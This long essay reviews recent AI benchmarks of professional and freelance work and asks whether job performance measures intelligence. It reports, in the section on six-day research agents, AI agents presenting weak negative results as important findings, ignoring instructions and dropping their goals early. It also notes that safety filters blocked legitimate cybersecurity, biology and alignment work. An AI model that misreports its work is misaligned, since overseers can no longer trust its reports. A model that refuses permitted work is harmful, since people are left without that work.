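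In November 2026, OpenAI reported results from GDPval v2, an internal benchmark with longer assignments in fields such as consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Without the actual scores, this gain doesn't show how well either model performed, so the 84.9 per cent from April remains the most useful figure for comparing AI with people.

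### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent and 6 per cent

Human experts judged GPT-5.5's output in both benchmarks, so the gap can't be due to a better model or a lenient AI judge. It must come mainly from differences in the tasks, the software and the rules for passing.

The most important difference between GDPval and the freelance projects is probably the kind of file they require. GDPval tasks mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides, which language models can produce by writing text or code. The freelance projects often require 3D models, technical drawings or video. Agents have to make much of this in graphical programs, which aren't always the ones a freelancer would choose. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers agents use. At launch, agents were most successful with sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval, which need less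 work in graphical programs.

Within the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on projects that take people longer. This suggests that project size doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of results, even though the Index's projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks. People spend some of those hours on fiddly work that a computer can do quickly. An agent can finish some programming jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

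The number of separate parts in a project may matter more than the hours it takes. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of doing each of these six parts well, and the chances are independent, it has a 53 per cent chance of doing all six well.

In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, an AI passes by doing at least as well as a professional. The Remote Labor Index is somewhat stricter because the work must also satisfy the client's brief, whereas in a simple comparison poor work can win if the other piece is worse. The freelancer's work had also satisfied a real client, while GDPval's professionals produced theirs for the benchmark.

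Blind judging can't explain much of the gap. In the slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues, the AI label's largest effect was 0.37 standard deviations. A penalty of that size would lower a score of 85 per cent to about 78 per cent, which is still far above 6 per cent.

Both benchmarks supply all the information the worker needs and require the work in one go, so these features don't explain the gap either. They do make both benchmarks less like a job, where an employee often has to find out which price list is current or notice that the client's instructions contradict each other.

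Working in one go can also put an AI at a disadvantage. A freelancer who isn't sure which shade of gold the client wants can ask, but the agent has to guess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model asks questions when a missing detail could change the result. Neither benchmark gives credit for this.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking results, as programmers have begun to do.

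Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's list of occupations. AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once and seldom made a sudden leap in a few of them. This may not apply to video or technical drawing, because the researchers chose only tasks that a language model could attempt. The number of complete jobs that AI can do could also still rise suddenly even if progress on tasks is gradual, as the example of an occupation with 27 tasks showed.

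### Simulated offices

Some benchmarks put the AI in a simulated office, where it has to find the information it needs. In APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, an agent does tasks in investment banking, management consulting or corporate law. The agent has access to files, many of which concern other clients or unfinished projects. One task is to work out whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law.

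Results on APEX-Agents support the view that length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard for AI. Its tasks take experts about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval. Yet in February 2026, the best model scored 30 per cent on APEX-Agents, while the best on GDPval scored 74 per cent. Some of this difference comes from the messy files, but not necessarily all of it. Mercor's experts deliberately made the tasks hard for AI, and the AI grader checks answers against a list of required facts instead of comparing them with a person's work.

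In November, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model scored 12 per cent on a newer, harder benchmark. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law. Fourteen specialist partners contributed 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software engineering. Agents normally have eight hours for a task, according to Under30CEO. In one task, an investment fund is buying about 62 per cent of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files.

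Later that month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but considered it bad at software engineering. This is surprising, since programming is usually thought to be one of AI's strengths.

Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, and left out government, real estate and insurance, so the 12 per cent isn't an estimate of how much office work AI can do. They argue that a benchmark based on each industry's share of the economy would miss where AI will matter most. Their choice makes sense for predicting AI companies' revenue, but estimating the wage-weighted share would require a sample of ordinary jobs.

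Safety filters also lowered some models' scores by blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend). An employer would also have to count a refusal as a failure, even if the model could do the work without the filter.

AI models score much higher on other benchmarks of long office tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work in 55 fields. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat this by 5.2 points on a measure that gives partial credit. With partial credit, an agent that completes nine out of ten steps in every assignment would score 90 per cent, but it would score zero if only finished assignments counted.

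Scores can differ widely between versions of the same benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several programs. Artificial Analysis reports 69 per cent for the same model on its own version. So a manager can't learn much from a single score about whether an AI can do the work in her office.

### Six days on a research question

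Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on something closer to a long assignment from an expert. Steve Newman, who had suggested trial projects as a test for AI, is a co-author. The team found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public. An agent worked on each paper's main question without seeing the paper, and the researchers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

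The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. They did all the engineering without human help. But the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents understood the questions and suggested approaches much like those of the original authors. They tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget unused, although the instructions had encouraged them to use the rest.

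The agents' response to criticism is especially relevant to a job. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got a recommendation to accept. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats to what they had already written rather than redesigning the experiments. They also ignored instructions about when to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. A manager would probably be less patient with a junior researcher who kept ignoring the same advice than with one whose experiment failed.

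Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the software around the model had caused the failures. They saw nearly all the same problems. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.8 or its set-up was unusually bad, but the study covers only two questions, both in AI research.

The authors knew when grading the papers that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred the methods they had used themselves. They had also worked on their questions for months, so they might have rejected a paper that a good human researcher wrote in six days too. Because the study didn't include that comparison, it shows that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but not that they did worse than a person would have in the same time.

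Blind review can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In 2025, ACL, a major language-technology conference, accepted a paper by an AI system called Zochi, which had some human help in preparing the manuscript. One acceptance doesn't show how often Zochi could get papers accepted.

The sceptical result fits the views of Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan, who already expected AI to change the economy slowly. But the researchers have released the authors' reviews and much of the agents' work for others to examine, and they plan to test more papers with newer models.

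### How close the trials come to a job

The table compares these studies with Project Vend, Anthropic's month-long experiment with a shop.

| Study | Real pay | Real client | Blind judging | Weeks of continuous work | Learning on the job | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Only for the original freelancers | Original brief, but not the verdict | No | No, up to 24 hours | No | No |
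| GDPval | No | No | Yes | No, about a day of human work | No | No |
| APEX-Agents | No | No | No human judge | No, about two hours of human work | No | No |
| GDPx | No | No | Unclear | No, normally up to eight hours | Not measured | Simulated workplace only |
| Kirgis and colleagues | No | Researchers judged work on their own question | No | No, six days | Feedback, but no measure of learning | No |
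| Project Vend | Sales, but no wage | Yes | No | Yes, about a month | Not measured | Yes |

None of these six studies combined blind judging with weeks of continuous work. None measured whether the AI made fewer mistakes as it gained experience, and none had an employer who paid for the AI's work and then decided whether to keep employing it.

Andon Labs has used AI agents in its shop and café for months, but as managers. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank used AI in real customer service, but neither tested whether it could hold a job.

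A company could fill much of the gap by adapting GDPval's method. It could give an agent and several new employees the same kind of work for three months, then ask experts to judge samples from the first and last weeks without knowing who produced them. This would show how good the agent was and whether it improved. The company would also have to record how much time colleagues spent answering the agent's questions and correcting its work, because the experts couldn't tell this from the finished work.

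## Is economic capacity the same as intelligence?

Suppose a company ran that three-month trial and the agent did as well as the new employees. The company would know that the agent could do the job. Many critics of job tests would accept this and still deny that the agent was intelligent, because they think that the ability to do work people will pay for is a different property. Their objection runs as follows:

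1. Pay depends on how scarce workers are, what it costs to replace them and how much customers want the product, as well as on how much thought the work takes.
2. A machine can take a person's job by being cheap and tireless, even if it thinks less well.
3. Nobody pays for a lot of difficult thinking.
4. So a machine could succeed at work without being intelligent, or be intelligent without succeeding at work.

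Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that economic value "is not a cognitive property". The paper sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, and shows that whether a system qualifies can depend on the definition. One example is the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support this claim under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on mental abilities or learning. Under an economic definition, the question remained open without evidence that machines could replace workers on a large scale. One researcher devised this comparison and did all the scoring, but the disagreement between the definitions is clear without the scores.

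The first step of the objection is a problem for Suleyman's test and for the wage-weighted share, because both depend on prices. It doesn't affect Ng's test, which compares the quality of the machine's work with a professional's, regardless of pay. A fixed wage would solve the problem in Mann's test. The last step is more serious because it applies to every job test.

### The payroll program

A company employs a clerk to run its payroll. Each month she multiplies hours by hourly rates, deducts tax and sends out 400 payslips. The company then buys a program that does this in a minute without mistakes, and uses it for 20 years. The program has done a paid job satisfactorily for longer than most people stay in one, yet hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

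A defender of job tests could reply that the program does only some of the clerk's tasks, and that a trial of the whole job would expose its limits. For example, the clerk calls a manager who forgets to send in his team's hours, and she suspects a typing error when a driver appears to have worked 500 hours in a month. But engineers could add an automatic reminder for the manager and a warning for any total above 250 hours. After 20 years of such additions, the program might handle everything that normally happens in a payroll office.

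The program would still fail when something new happened. Suppose the government introduces paid leave for people caring for a sick parent and sends every company a notice. The clerk reads it, asks a colleague about one unclear paragraph, and applies the new rule the following month. The program keeps applying the old rules until an engineer reads the notice and changes the code. A month-long trial would reveal this difference only if the law changed that month.

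### Skill that a developer can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that when an engineer solves a problem and writes the solution down as a program, the intelligence was the engineer's. By this argument, the engineers' additions don't make the program more intelligent, just as writing a proof on paper doesn't make the paper more intelligent.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. To measure it, a tester has to know what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had since, and how far the new tasks differ from anything it had seen before. A highly intelligent system becomes good at unfamiliar tasks with little prior knowledge and little practice.

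Suppose two machines start with the same knowledge and both learn to handle 90 per cent of refund calls correctly. One needs 100 practice calls and the other 100,000. By Chollet's definition, the first machine is far more intelligent. A manager who saw only their work after training couldn't tell them apart.

Developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by building in more knowledge or using more training data. In his extreme example, a program stores a vast number of situations, each with a suitable response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and gives the same response. With unlimited examples, such a program could play any video game well, but it would hardly be able to generalise.

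His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

This also explains Newman's warning that one good performance is better evidence about a person than about a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used general intelligence to learn it. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task consists of learning many different skills.

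ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, applies the argument to economic definitions of AGI. In October 2024, its home page gave the definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, and labelled it "Consensus but wrong". A later page, *ARC-AGI Series*, is milder, calling such automation "a useful goal" but still "an incorrect measure of intelligence". It defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

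*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that intelligence is only learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of it. A doctor with 30 years' experience may learn new software more slowly than a student, and many people would still count her judgement as part of her intelligence. The case against job tests requires only that a developer can give a system skill at a known job without making it an efficient learner.

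Chollet wrote before today's language models, and his program of stored responses describes them poorly because they can handle many requests that no developer foresaw. But they have learned from an enormous amount of text, so it is hard to tell how much of their skill at office work comes from examples of similar work in that text.

### The mathematician nobody employs

A woman who proves new theorems at home is plainly intelligent, even if she earns nothing because no university has offered her a post and nobody else will pay for theorems.

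Her case is less of a problem for job tests than it seems, because they measure whether someone *could* do a job. She would probably make a decent bookkeeper after a few weeks' training, and a tester who gave her the chance would find this out.

Suppose instead that she fails every trial. She is rude to clients, and she hands in the accounts three weeks late because she spent the time thinking about prime numbers. Her employers would be right to dismiss her, but they could not conclude from her failure that she lacked intelligence. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) give a reason to expect such cases in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. Integrity tests, which largely measure conscientiousness, help predict job performance even though their scores are unrelated to mental ability.

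A machine that proved theorems as well as she does but remembered nothing from the day before would also fail most month-long trials. Whether it was generally intelligent would depend on whether memory counts as part of general intelligence.

### A test of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes memory among the abilities an AGI must have. It defines an AGI as an AI with at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's scores in different mental tests are related. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100.

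| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

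Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately keep economic value out of their definition of AGI. They point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. This is a good objection to defining AGI by profit, but a weaker one to job tests, because an iPhone couldn't hold a job. They also don't offer their score as a prediction of automation. They define a separate term for that, "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

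Their co-authors include Brynjolfsson, who warned of the Turing Trap, and Mantas Mazeika, first author on the Remote Labor Index. So even researchers who study AI's economic effects have backed a definition of AGI that leaves those effects out.

Testing abilities directly has its own problems. Aguilera Briones observes that a century of testing people doesn't show that the same questions measure the same abilities in a machine. The total score can also mislead, since Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system could score 90 without being able to store any long-term memories, which would severely limit what it could do.

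Developers partly make up for models' weak long-term memory by letting them reread a very long record of what has happened so far. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. A month of work in a call centre would be a good test of that prediction. A job test can therefore reveal that a model lacks a mental ability even when its total score across abilities is high.

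### How intelligence and job performance are related in people

Psychologists have measured mental ability and job performance in tens of thousands of workers. They express the relationship as a correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

Schmidt and Hunter reported a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and performance in jobs of medium complexity, based on an analysis of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Most studies in this field measure performance by supervisors' ratings. The correlation was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, but only 0.23 for completely unskilled ones. On these figures, doing a complicated job well is better evidence of intelligence than doing a simple one well.

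Later researchers think the 1998 figures are too high. The dispute is over how to correct for studies that include only the people employers hired. If a company hires only the half of applicants with the best test scores, its employees' scores vary much less than the applicants' scores. This makes the test look less useful than it is, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards.

In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier researchers had adjusted the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance upward by far too much. When a company hires the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of scores among those hired is only about 60 per cent of the spread among all applicants, which calls for a large correction. But most studies tested existing employees, whom companies had usually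 chosen in some other way, such as by interview. Choosing people in these ways rarely reduces the spread of test scores by more than a tenth, yet earlier researchers had applied the large correction to these studies too.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), a follow-up by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, puts the revised correlation at 0.31. The correlation also varies considerably between settings. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.22.

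The table shows what these correlations would mean if performance and mental ability both followed a bell curve. For a correlation *r*, the chance that someone with above-average performance also has above-average mental ability is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians. If performance and ability were unrelated, the chance would be 50 per cent.

| Estimate | Correlation | Chance that a better-than-average worker has above-average mental ability |
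|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, medium-complexity jobs | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 60% |
| *A Contemporary Look* | 0.22 | 57% |

Some psychologists reject the lower estimates. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that Sackett and colleagues often didn't correct for the narrower spread of scores and didn't take the complexity of jobs into account. *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), continues the argument. But even on the highest estimate in the table, a third of better-than-average workers would have below-average mental ability.

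Supervisors' ratings aren't the only reason for the modest correlations. Some employers give applicants a sample of the work to do, much as Ng's judge would. According to Schmidt and Hunter, scores on these work samples correlate only 0.38 with mental ability.

None of this shows that jobs can be done without intelligence. Nearly everyone who applies to be a bookkeeper can read, so differences in reading ability may hardly affect who does the job well, but someone who couldn't read at all couldn't do it. The correlations compare people with one another, and all of them have the general intelligence that AGI researchers hope to match. They are a reason not to rank two workers' intelligence by their job performance, but they can't show whether a machine without general intelligence could do the job.

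Schmidt and Hunter found that mental ability improves job performance mainly because more able people learn more about the job, and learn it faster. In jobs without supervisory duties, the direct effect of ability on performance is about a fifth as large as its effect through job knowledge. So a person's good performance is evidence of intelligence partly because the person had to learn the job. A developer can put much of the same knowledge into a machine before it starts work, which removes that part of the evidence.

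### What defenders of job tests can reply

Nilsson can answer the payroll example easily, because he claims only that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do people's jobs. This doesn't imply that every machine that can do a job has human-level intelligence. But Nilsson also measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. That measure works only if each additional job is at least some evidence of progress, and another payroll program would provide very little.

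The mathematician doesn't refute Nilsson's claim, though she is a better counterexample. His claim is about human-level AI, which should be able to do what people in general do, and one person's bad habits don't limit what people in general can do. A machine with her strengths and weaknesses might be intelligent without being human-level in his sense.

Another reply is that paid work can still indicate intelligence if it requires breadth and learning on the job. Passing a job trial can be evidence that a machine is general without proving it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine is general, and that a general machine would pass a given trial 80 per cent of the time. A machine specially trained for that job might pass 40 per cent of the time. If the tester keeps the job secret and includes rules that the machine has to learn during the trial, a specialised machine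 might pass only 10 per cent of the time.

| Result | Chance that the machine is general, after a familiar job | After a secret job with new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 10% | 10% |
| One pass | 18% | 47% |
| Three passes | 47% | 98% |

One pass in a secret job is therefore as much evidence as three in familiar ones. The calculation generously assumes that the trials are independent, though a machine trained for insurance claims might also do well at processing loans. But it shows that a job test would need secret jobs to answer Chollet, who made an exception for tasks that consist of learning many different skills. A collection of narrow programs would fail such a test.

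Suleyman and Mann want to measure AI's impact on the world, so they don't need to restore the link. Aguilera Briones considers this aim the best defence of economic definitions, since AI's effect on work is what society cares about. Chollet would not object, because he accepts task performance as a good measure when somebody only wants the task done. A company that wants correct payslips doesn't need to know whether its software is intelligent, but it can't cite the payslips as evidence of AGI.

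### New puzzles and paid work

If learning ability and economic capacity are different, AI systems might do much better on tests of one than of the other. ARC Prize tries to measure learning ability with puzzles. In the early versions of its tests, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the player must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. ARC Prize restricts the puzzles to basic knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, so that knowing a lot of facts is no advantage.

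The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles, according to Aguilera Briones. That contest is a poor guide to the newest commercial models. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of interactive environments in which the player has to discover what to do, and people can solve all of them.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch. In September, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and manages its record of what has happened.

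| Harness for GPT-6 Astra | Who designed its memory features | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same for every company's model | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | OpenAI | 99.9% |

The Standard score is fairer for comparing models. The 37-point difference shows how hard it is to say which part of the system is intelligent. A sceptic could call OpenAI's memory features bought skill, while a defender could compare them to a notebook, which a person would be allowed to use. An employer wouldn't care, because it would hire the model and its software together.

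Results on paid work look different from those on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 passed about 4 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index when it could do almost nothing in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5 later passed only about 16 per cent of the projects, although GPT-6 Astra did far better than that on ARC-AGI-3 with either harness. These last two are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that any one system is good at new puzzles and bad at paid work.

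The percentages also don't share a scale. A model that learns quickly could still fail a freelance project because it can't use the design software. A large gap between the same model's two scores would be evidence that the tests require different things, but it wouldn't show which test better measures intelligence.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't prove that a model can learn anything a person can. Aguilera Briones raises the possibility that ARC's puzzles measure only skill at one kind of puzzle. ARC's defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real weakness. That is a good reason to take low scores seriously but a weaker reason to trust high ones, because developers know what kind of puzzle to expect even if they haven't seen the ones in the test. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

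A tester could measure learning ability with paid work instead. She could commission a new design program that nobody had used before and give its manual to an AI and 20 freelancers. They would all do practice projects, with a client's comments after each one, until their work was good enough to sell. If the freelancers needed ten projects and the AI needed 500, a company might still want to use the AI, since it could finish all 500 in a weekend. But by Chollet's definition, the AI would be much less intelligent than the freelancers.

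## Is the employer's verdict a measure of intelligence?

A company that used the slow-learning AI for its design work would be making a business decision, not giving an opinion about the AI's intelligence. Mann's test relies on decisions like this. So even if a job requires a lot of intelligence, critics can object to using the employer as the judge:

1. A manager's decision to keep a worker depends on how much she likes the worker, what she expected, company politics and the cost of a replacement, as well as on the work.
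2. Two managers can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same work.
3. The worker is no more intelligent in one office than in the other.
4. So the decision doesn't measure the worker's intelligence.

Suppose two shops each hire a remote bookkeeper for a month. Both bookkeepers are copies of the same AI, though neither shop's manager knows this, and each records 597 invoices correctly and three wrongly. Anna, who manages the first shop, keeps her bookkeeper because she has been advertising the job for weeks without a reply and enjoys its cheerful messages. Ben, who manages the second, ends the contract because his last bookkeeper never made a mistake and the owner's niece wants the job.

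Both managers may have done what was best for their shops. A tester could reduce the difference by fixing the wage, guaranteeing a replacement and excluding the niece. It is harder to remove the effects of how much a manager likes a worker and what the manager expects, because these can affect how good the work seems.

Managers' decisions can measure intelligence even when two managers reach opposite verdicts, just as two cheap thermometers can differ by a degree and still measure temperature. Opposite verdicts show that the measure is imperfect, and how imperfect it is depends on how often managers disagree.

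### How often supervisors agree

Psychologists measure how closely supervisors agree by having two of them rate the same employees and correlating the ratings. For years, researchers mostly used a figure of 0.52, from a 1996 analysis of 40 studies, according to Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. Newer estimates are higher. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) included only studies in which both raters directly supervised the employee, and found an average of 0.65. The average was 0.67 for ratings collected for research and 0.60 for ratings companies collected for their own use.

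*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) also found a reliability of 0.65, from 132 samples. Supervisors agreed less about managers (0.57) than about other employees (0.68).

To see what 0.65 means for hiring, suppose two managers would each keep 70 per cent of workers and their ratings follow a bell curve. They would disagree on about 24 per cent of workers, compared with 42 per cent if they decided at random. Of the workers one manager let go, the other would have kept about 40 per cent. A manager's verdict is therefore informative, but one dismissal is weak evidence that a worker was bad.

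Real managers may disagree more often than this, because a correlation doesn't reflect how strict each manager is. Two managers who rank the same workers in the same order can have perfectly correlated ratings even if one would keep nine-tenths of them and the other only half.

Jackson and colleagues studied why ratings differ, using samples of 392 and 342 employees. More than 49 per cent of the variation was related to who gave the rating. General differences between employees explained a little over 27 per cent, and separate qualities, such as teamwork or communication, explained between 1 and 11 per cent. One possible reason is the halo effect, in which a supervisor forms an overall impression of someone and lets it influence every item on the form.

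Supervisors can also disagree for good reasons. One may mostly see an employee deal with clients while another sees them organise deliveries, and the employee may be better at one task than the other. Jackson and colleagues cite provisional estimates of around 0.8 for fields such as healthcare, where two raters often watch the same person at the same time. On the same assumptions, a figure of 0.8 would reduce opposite verdicts from 24 to 18 per cent.

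A remote worker's manager may see little of the work and depend on the worker's own account of it, which is a poor substitute for watching. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, an analysis of 115 samples, found a correlation of only 0.22 between people's ratings of their own work and their supervisors' ratings of it.

### ELIZA and the good impression

A program can make a good impression without understanding anything. One example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s and that Jones and Bergen later used to check their interrogators. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), explains how it imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words in a message and responded to the one Weizenbaum had ranked highest. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind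 about their father, because "father" ranked above "everybody". It also stored sentences containing words such as "my". When a later message had no key word, it could bring up one of these sentences again, as if it had been thinking about what the person had said.

Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. This suggests she treated the program as someone to confide in, but not that she would have hired it. Block notes that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they were trying to find out what it could do.

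Employers are harder to fool than people having a chat, because they can check the work, for example by seeing whether the accounts balance. But the tricks used by the chatbot ELIZA could still help in a job that involves some conversation. An AI bookkeeper that remembers its employer's trouble with a supplier and asks how it turned out will seem attentive. If the employer judges by overall impression, they may then rate its bookkeeping more highly too.

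Block also worries about the opposite mistake, in which a judge rejects an intelligent machine because its style of thinking seems mechanical. Asking the judge directly whether the machine is intelligent wouldn't define intelligence, because the definition would depend on judgements of intelligence. Block thinks it silly to tie the nature of intelligence so closely to what people happen to think.

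### Turing's "emotional concept"

Turing may have deliberately tied intelligence to the observer's judgment. In a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He added that if we can explain and predict what it does, we are hardly tempted to call it intelligent.

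Turing then described an early version of the imitation game, played with chess. A judge plays against two opponents, one of whom chooses moves freely while the other follows written rules, as a computer would. Turing had tried something similar, and reported that the judge might find it hard to tell the opponents apart.

Diane Proudfoot (2022) argues in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* that Turing used "emotional" to mean what philosophers now call response-dependent. On some accounts, colour is response-dependent, so a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. Similarly, she reads Turing as saying that a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game that allows almost any question.

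Proudfoot discusses other scholars who read Turing differently. Peter Millican and Bernardo Gonçalves think he used "emotional" to warn against prejudice. Shlomo Danziger thinks the important question for Turing was whether society would come to see machines as intelligent. Proudfoot replies that Turing thought it absurd to use an opinion poll to settle whether machines can think.

*The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a more modest reading that treats success in the imitation game only as evidence about how the machine works. Job tests are easiest to defend on this reading, because it doesn't require the claim that a manager's decision helps to make a machine intelligent.

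Proudfoot's reading would give the employer's verdict much more authority. If intelligence, like colour, depends on how observers respond, then a verdict given under proper conditions is part of what makes the machine intelligent. The verdict's dependence on people would then be no objection to it.

### Proper conditions for an employer

Judging colour properly requires good light and normal sight. The conditions that Proudfoot finds in Turing's game suggest what an employer would need:

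| In the imitation game | In a job trial |
|---|---|
| The interrogator is not an expert on machines | The manager knows the job but is not an AI expert |
| The interrogator can ask about almost anything | The manager can assign anything that belongs to the job |
| A machine and a person answer the same interrogator | Machines and people work for the same manager, who doesn't know which is which |
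| Hiding the players keeps looks from affecting the result | A fixed wage and available replacements keep cost and staff shortages from affecting the result |

Neither Anna nor Ben meets these conditions, so their disagreement doesn't refute a response-dependent account. Two people can also disagree about a tomato's colour if one sees it under a green lamp.

However, a tester can't define a proper employer as one who recognises intelligence. Wheeler (2020) explains in *Deceptive Appearances* that a response-dependent account becomes trivial if it defines the right observers as those who give the right answers.

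Even a perfect employer answers a different question from Turing's interrogator. We conclude that a tomato is red because it looks red to us. In the same way, a manager's wish to keep a worker supports the conclusion that the worker is worth keeping, but not that the worker is intelligent. Managers kept the payroll program for 20 years, though it never seemed intelligent to any of them. To apply Proudfoot's account to a job, the tester would also have to find out whether the worker appeared intelligent.

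Wheeler sees a further problem with saying that being intelligent is just appearing so to the right judge. Judging that something is intelligent takes intelligence, so the account seems to use what it is supposed to explain. A similar account of redness avoids this problem, because we can describe the experience of seeing red without saying that the experience itself is red.

He thinks Turing's view is closer to how we think about water. People first identified water by its look, taste and feel, and later learned that it is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical structure wouldn't be water, just as fool's gold isn't gold. In the same way, a machine that convinces a judge provisionally counts as intelligent, but whether it is intelligent ultimately depends on the kind of computation inside it.

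This suits a job trial better, because it allows the manager to be wrong about whether the worker is intelligent. If Anna learned that her bookkeeper had been reading its replies from a script, she might stop thinking it intelligent but still want to keep it. But she would need to know which kinds of computation count as intelligent, and there is no agreement on that like the agreement among chemists on what water is made of.

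### A worker that looks everything up

Block's best-known argument is about a machine with such a script. Programmers write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side always replies sensibly, and the machine stores them all. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that began exactly as the current one has and gives the next line. It would do as well in an hour-long Turing test as an intelligent person, although it only looks up its replies.

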